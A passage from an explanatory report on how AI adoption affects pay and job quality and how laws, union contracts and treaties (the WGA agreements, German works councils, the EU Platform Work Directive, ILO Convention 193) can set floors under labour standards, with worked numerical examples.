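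The evidence for lower pay is strongest for junior staff. A February 2026 Dallas Fed analysis, also cited in the CNBC story, found no direct link between AI exposure and pay overall, but possible downward pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience. The better studies suggest that any effect on experienced workers' pay has been small so far. Most of these data end by mid-2026, so they don't capture the effects of newer AI systems.

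### Changes that pay data miss

None of these studies measures how much say people have over their work, how fast they have to work, or how secure their jobs are. If a company raises a customer service agent's hourly target or takes away the agent's power to approve refunds, wage surveys and payroll records show no change. Job satisfaction surveys cover some of these changes, but they rarely follow the same firm before and after it adopts AI.

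Loss of job security is also hard to see. If a company replaces its employees with freelancers who do the same work on worse terms, its payroll records show only that it has fewer jobs.

The data also do not show why pay changed. Like the surveys of translators' prices, they cannot distinguish between weaker demand, easier entry and a response to a rival's price cut. Even if Apollo's 6.7-point estimate were exactly right, it would not prove that firms were in a race.

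### How to look for a race

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of several problems with measuring AI's effect by comparing firms that adopt it with firms that don't. For example, adopters may already have been growing faster, and other firms may respond before they adopt it themselves.

Comparing AI users with non-users, as the Danish study does, would be especially misleading during a race. Suppose firms that adopt AI cut pay by 5 percent, and their rivals cut pay by 4 percent to match their prices. The difference between the two groups would be only 1 percentage point, so a researcher might conclude that AI had hardly affected pay.

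A better study would look directly at firms that have not adopted AI and ask how they respond to those that have. Call centres would be a good place to start, because their rivals for contracts are often not their rivals for workers. Researchers could compare three kinds of call centre, none of which uses AI yet:

| Rivals for contracts use AI | Nearby employers use AI | Likely reason if pay or job quality falls |
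|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Competition for customers |
| No | Yes | Worse outside options for workers |
| No | No | Something else, such as a weak economy |

Researchers would also need to know how the rivals used AI. A rival that gives its agents a better tool and keeps their pay and conditions the same could still win contracts by working faster. That would put pressure on other call centres, but it would not be a race to lower standards. Researchers would therefore need to compare call centres whose rivals used AI to cut pay or job quality with those whose rivals used it to help their staff.

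Rivals may also have adopted AI because customers had started to demand lower prices, which would have put every call centre under pressure anyway. Researchers could avoid this problem if a software supplier introduced an AI tool to call centres at different times for technical reasons. Some call centres would then face a rival using AI months before similar ones did.

The study would need to follow the same workers for several years and record their total pay, hours, targets, contracts and freedom to make decisions. It would also need each firm's prices, profits and quality of service, since cheaper or better service for customers could offset some of the harm to workers. The most revealing firms would be those that refused to make their jobs worse. If they kept their contracts and stayed profitable, competition was not forcing the others to make theirs worse.

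## Laws and collective agreements that set a floor

A firm that refuses to make its jobs worse may lose business to rivals that make theirs worse. A law can prevent this by setting a floor, a minimum standard that the rivals have to meet too. A collective agreement, which is a contract between a union and one or more employers, can do the same. But firms can often get around a floor, and a badly designed one can hurt the people it is meant to help.

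### How a shared floor works

In the earlier newspaper example, readers couldn't judge quality, so competition pushed every publisher to degrade its jobs. This cut the monthly cost per subscriber from $10 to $8 but made the paper worth $4 less to each reader.

Suppose a law now makes every newspaper give its reporters enough time to check their stories, and this restores the good jobs. No publisher can charge less than $10 without losing money, so none can take readers from the others by making its jobs worse. Readers pay $2 more for a paper worth $4 more, and publishers break even, as they did before.

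Publishers would struggle to do this without a law or a union, because each would gain by breaking a voluntary pact. Such a pact might also violate competition law.

A law has to cover whatever firms would otherwise cut. If it only set a minimum hourly wage, publishers could still give reporters less time for each story. The law also has to be enforced. A newspaper with 100,000 subscribers would save $200,000 a month by secretly degrading its jobs. If inspectors took two years to catch the newspaper, the fine would have to exceed $4.8 million to make cheating unprofitable.

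### Legal ways round a floor

Firms can also legally avoid a floor by automating the work, moving it abroad, or giving it to freelancers and subcontractors whom the rules don't cover.

Suppose a publisher can produce its paper for $8 per subscriber with reporters in degraded jobs. It could also use freelancers for $8.50, staff abroad for $9, or AI and hardly any reporters for $9.50. If the law improves the reporters' jobs and raises the $8 cost to $10, all three alternatives become cheaper than employing them. To keep the publisher from switching, lawmakers would have to block all three or set a floor low enough to keep the cost below $8.50.

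Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) reviewed negotiations over AI on several continents for the ILO in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*. They concluded that negotiations work better when employers can't easily abandon their existing workforce, when workers have a collective voice, and when unions also stand up for people outside their core membership. Moving work abroad is much easier for a bank with a call centre, for example, than for a hospital that needs nurses on site.

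### Screenwriters and the rewriting fee

Hollywood screenwriters set a floor under their pay without banning AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates minimum fees with the studios, and writers earn more for a new script than for rewriting an existing one. They feared that studios would generate a first draft with AI and then hire a writer to "rewrite" it for the lower fee, even if the writer had to do nearly all the work.

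Suppose the minimum pay is $100,000 for a new script and $40,000 for a rewrite. A studio that hired a writer to rewrite an AI draft would then save $60,000, even if the draft were useless.

The Guild won protection from this in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under the contract, as Doellgast and colleagues summarise it, AI cannot write or rewrite "literary material", meaning scripts and similar work. AI text also doesn't count as source material, the existing work that a writer adapts. A writer who receives an AI draft therefore gets the fee and credit of a first writer. In the example, the studio pays $100,000 with or without the draft, so it has a reason to supply one only if the draft is useful. Studios must also disclose any AI text they give to writers and can't require writers to use AI.

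The contract protects the fee for each script but doesn't guarantee how many scripts studios will order. If AI helps one writer do the work of two, a studio can still hire fewer writers. Producers who haven't signed the contract can ignore it.

The Guild negotiated a new agreement in 2026 that runs until May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections. It also requires companies to tell the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary doesn't mention any right to be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

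Another new term sets a higher minimum for "page-one" rewrites, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. The minimum is $57,500 for a high-budget film and $31,500 for a low-budget one. This stops studios from paying the ordinary rewriting fee for what is almost a new script, a purpose similar to that of an AI rule, although the term isn't specifically about AI.

The Guild's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs. The companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more, while most minimum fees will rise by only 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three. The Guild doesn't blame AI for the lost jobs, but the shortfall shows how a union can keep its minimum fees and still struggle to fund its members' health care if they get less work.

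### Call centres with stronger and weaker unions

Call centres are useful for comparing countries because they do similar work everywhere. Doellgast, Holtgrewe and Deery (2009) found that call centres in countries with strong labour institutions, such as France, Germany and Sweden, dismissed fewer people, monitored performance less and involved workers more in how they did their jobs than call centres in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

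In both groups of countries, jobs were better where workers had collective bargaining at their own workplace and where the company ran the call centre itself instead of outsourcing it. National culture alone can't explain that pattern. But companies that already treat staff well may be more likely to keep the work in-house, so the survey doesn't prove that bargaining caused the difference. The survey also predates today's AI by many years.

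Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady later studied software that monitors and directs call-centre staff at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives at both companies limited what the software could do, but they relied on different legal rights and forms of cooperation. In Norway, the union complained about video monitoring to the data protection agency, which found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy. Management then returned to more cooperative talks, and the union helped limit how far speech-analysis software could be used to judge individuals.

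The German company Deutsche Telekom has some of the most detailed rules. Its managers can collect performance figures only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own figures, but team leaders can't ask for them. Under the wage condition from the section on monitoring, such a rule makes shirking harder to catch, so the employer has to keep paying extra to motivate people. This is good for workers but costs the company money, unless less monitoring also makes people more willing to work hard.

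Unions in North America have also won some protections, which Sean O'Brady, one of the researchers, describes in Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*. One agreement forbids managers from using keyword searches to track calls, and many give workers about to lose their jobs a right to another position in the company. But AI has weakened an older protection, the rule that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone. A union used to be able to answer a complaint about one bad call by pointing to a year of good results. Now a manager can search AI transcripts of every call for mistakes, and even the best workers make some. O'Brady says arbitrators often don't see that the employer has singled someone out.

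These studies show what unions negotiated better than they measure the effect on pay, jobs or service. Workers have strong representation in both Germany and Norway, so comparing the two can't show what would have happened without it. North America differs from them in many other ways, which makes the effect of representation hard to isolate. The Norwegian case is still fairly good evidence that enforcement can change how a company behaves, because the talks resumed after the agency's decision.

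Deutsche Telekom may also be unusual. Doellgast and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of German managers and works councillors in which about half reported cooperation over AI and half reported conflict.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes more direct evidence from an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. Three firms is a very small sample, though, and German workers already had legal rights to back up their opinions.

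Outsourcing remains a problem even where unions are strong. Under a 2010 agreement at Deutsche Telekom, automation should first reduce subcontracting, which protects the company's own staff partly at the expense of subcontractors' workers. In South Korea, KB Bank decided not to end its contracts with two call-centre companies after media attention and political pressure. The call-centre workers' union then began to campaign for the bank to employ them directly.

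### What German works councils can block

Employees in German companies can elect a works council to represent them. The council's power over an AI tool depends on how the employer wants to use the tool, according to the law firm Covington's guide *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), which covers the law as of July 2026.

| What the employer plans | What the works council can do |
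|---|---|
| AI that can monitor behaviour or performance | Withhold agreement |
| Rules for how staff must use AI tools | Withhold agreement |
| AI-based principles for assessing staff, or guidelines for choosing whom to dismiss | Withhold agreement |
| AI that affects health and safety | Negotiate protective measures |
| New AI systems and changes to workforce plans | Demand information and consultation |
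| A major reorganisation because of AI | Negotiate, and force the employer to agree compensation |

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee can decide whether the employer may use the tool and on what conditions. A works council can therefore delay a monitoring tool and win limits on it, but it doesn't have a permanent veto. An employer that goes ahead without agreement risks a court order to switch the tool off.

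The works council has much less control over job cuts. Until the two sides agree or the committee decides, it can stop a company from introducing software that scores each call-centre agent. If the company wants to close the call centre because a chatbot can do the work, the council can get compensation for the staff but can't save their jobs.

Workers who get their shifts and jobs from an app may not be able to elect a works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) points out that, under German law, a workplace needs some local management, which these workers may not have. The German government also wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, and expects employers and unions to propose changes to the law.

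### European rules for platform work

One of the main ways firms get around a floor is to treat employees as self-employed. The European Union (EU) has tried to stop this with its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed.

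The directive has three main parts:

- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them. Workers can contest important decisions and ask a person to review them, and only a person can suspend or dismiss someone.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems, and give workers a private way to communicate with one another.

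The directive doesn't set a rate of pay, but employees are entitled to minimum wages and other protections that the self-employed lack. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. Most of the platforms they worked for treat workers as self-employed.

Human review could also prevent many mistakes. Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli work, surveyed platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had locked them out of their accounts at least once, and platforms later cleared nearly half of those people of wrongdoing.

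EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time. A Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), lists Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania among its topics. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by the start of December. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing worker protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

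The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in writing the directive into national law. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. Courts and regulators can also use older laws against platforms. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

Even a good national law could leave a gap for subcontractors. A platform could accept that its riders are employees but leave a small subcontractor responsible for their wages. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how German food-delivery platforms use subcontracted workers. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher support.

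The directive covers only platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that people in ordinary jobs remain poorly protected, because software can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. At the end of November 2026, the commissioner in charge hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to approve it, and countries would probably get years to apply it.

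### A global treaty and American state bills

In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for platform work. It covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), it applies to both employees and the self-employed, so a platform can't avoid it by classifying its workers as self-employed.

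The ILO's gig economy convention binds only countries that ratify it, and they then have to write it into their own laws (Garcia (2026), *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*). This matters more for translation or data labelling than for taxi rides, because a company can send online work to a country that hasn't ratified the convention. The ILO's founders had the same worry about countries that refused to adopt humane labour conditions.

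In the United States, most attempts to regulate management by software have come from the states. California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have required employers to tell workers when they used software to help make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Newsom agreed that such software could harm workers, but thought the bill was too broad and would require notices about even harmless tools.

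State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a revised version of his bill, SB 947, in 2026. Starting in January 2027, rules from California's privacy agency will require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make important decisions about them, including decisions about pay and dismissal. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment, so an employer may be able to avoid them by having a manager genuinely review each decision.

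Individually set pay has proved even harder to regulate. A 2025 bill in Colorado would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set people's wages, but it failed.

Notices alone probably won't raise pay much. A driver who learns that software has calculated the lowest fare they will accept still needs another job to go to. Disclosure helps more if drivers can compare their pay, as Uber's British drivers eventually did, and then bargain together or go to court.

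### Should policy target the technology?

The Economic Policy Institute would rather strengthen workers' bargaining position generally, which can also keep careful jobs profitable. Unlike detailed rules about software, this approach doesn't require lawmakers to predict what AI will do next. A worker who can afford to quit can refuse a harmful use of AI even if lawmakers didn't foresee it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want to influence the technology. One of their nine proposals is to change the American tax code, which taxes firms more for hiring people than for investing in software or equipment.

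Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax, and software that does the same job costs $110. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the software, the worker costs $125 and the software costs $115.50. The firm buys the software, even though the worker would be cheaper without taxes. If both tax rates were 15 percent, the worker would cost $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm would keep the worker.

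Equal taxes would remove an artificial reason to automate, but they wouldn't stop firms from automating to avoid paying rents. In the earlier example of a $27 job that a machine could do for $24, the machine stays cheaper at any equal tax rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated job, which would go further by deliberately making automation more expensive.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have more control over how their expertise is used to train AI. The customer-support assistant in an earlier section learned partly from the company's best agents, who gained little from it. Agents might earn something if each could sell the right to use their own conversations, but the company may need only a few good agents' records, so those who sold early would leave the others with little to bargain over. A union that negotiated for all of them could prevent this race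 to sell first. The screenwriters' new right to discuss training licences is a small step towards such collective bargaining.

Governments could also set standards as customers. Public insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of American health spending in 2023, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using that spending to encourage AI that supports health workers. If every hospital had to meet the same conditions to receive public money, a hospital that met them would not lose business to one that didn't. The officials who wrote the conditions would need to understand AI well, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the government has too few people who do.

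### Who a floor can hurt

A pay floor can shut out the newcomers who would gain most from AI. Suppose an amateur who earned $22 an hour can produce reporting worth $30 an hour with an AI editor. If an agreement sets a minimum of $35 an hour for reporters, no newspaper will hire the amateur. The existing reporters keep their pay, but the amateur misses out on a raise of up to $8 an hour, and readers miss out on cheaper news.

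When employers have monopsony power, though, a moderate floor can raise both pay and employment. Suppose three people could each produce $20 worth of work an hour, and would accept no less than $12, $14 and $18 respectively. An employer that pays everyone the same rate earns the most by hiring two people at $14, for a profit of $12 an hour. Raising pay to $18 to attract the third would cut that profit to $6.

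If the law sets a minimum of $18, the employer can no longer save money by hiring fewer people at a lower rate, so it hires all three and still makes $6. At a minimum of $21, it hires nobody. The right minimum therefore depends on how much power employers have, which varies between towns and occupations.

Floors can also protect incumbents who don't need protection. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of the American Medical Association, which has resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do, although they can handle many diagnoses and treatments. Research on occupational licences generally finds that they raise prices and, at best, have mixed effects on quality. A profession threatened by AI could easily present such a barrier as protection against a race to the bottom. One way to tell a barrier from a floor is to ask whether a newcomer who meets the standard is free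 to do the work. The Guild's contract guarantees the minimum fee to anyone a studio hires under it, whereas a ban on nurse practitioners doing certain work excludes even those who could do it well.

Rules may also delay useful tools. If software would help a hospital treat more patients, a six-month dispute with its works council hurts patients who are not represented in the negotiations. Rules that protect pay or limit particular uses of data are likely to do less harm of this kind than a ban on the tool. The screenwriters' contract lets a studio use AI where it improves the work, and Deutsche Telekom can analyse how a team is doing without scoring each member.

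There is still little evidence on what happens to pay, but results from delivery work are a reason for caution. In January 2024, Seattle introduced a minimum payment for each app-based delivery. The economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but customers tipped less and established drivers got fewer deliveries. These drivers spent more time waiting without pay, and their monthly earnings did not increase overall. Higher pay per delivery doesn't help drivers much when there are too many of them for the available work.

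New York City's minimum for ride-hailing drivers avoids part of this problem because its formula accounts for waiting time. This gives the companies a reason to limit how many drivers are waiting, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Drivers who could get onto the app earned more per hour, while others lost the chance to work when they wanted.
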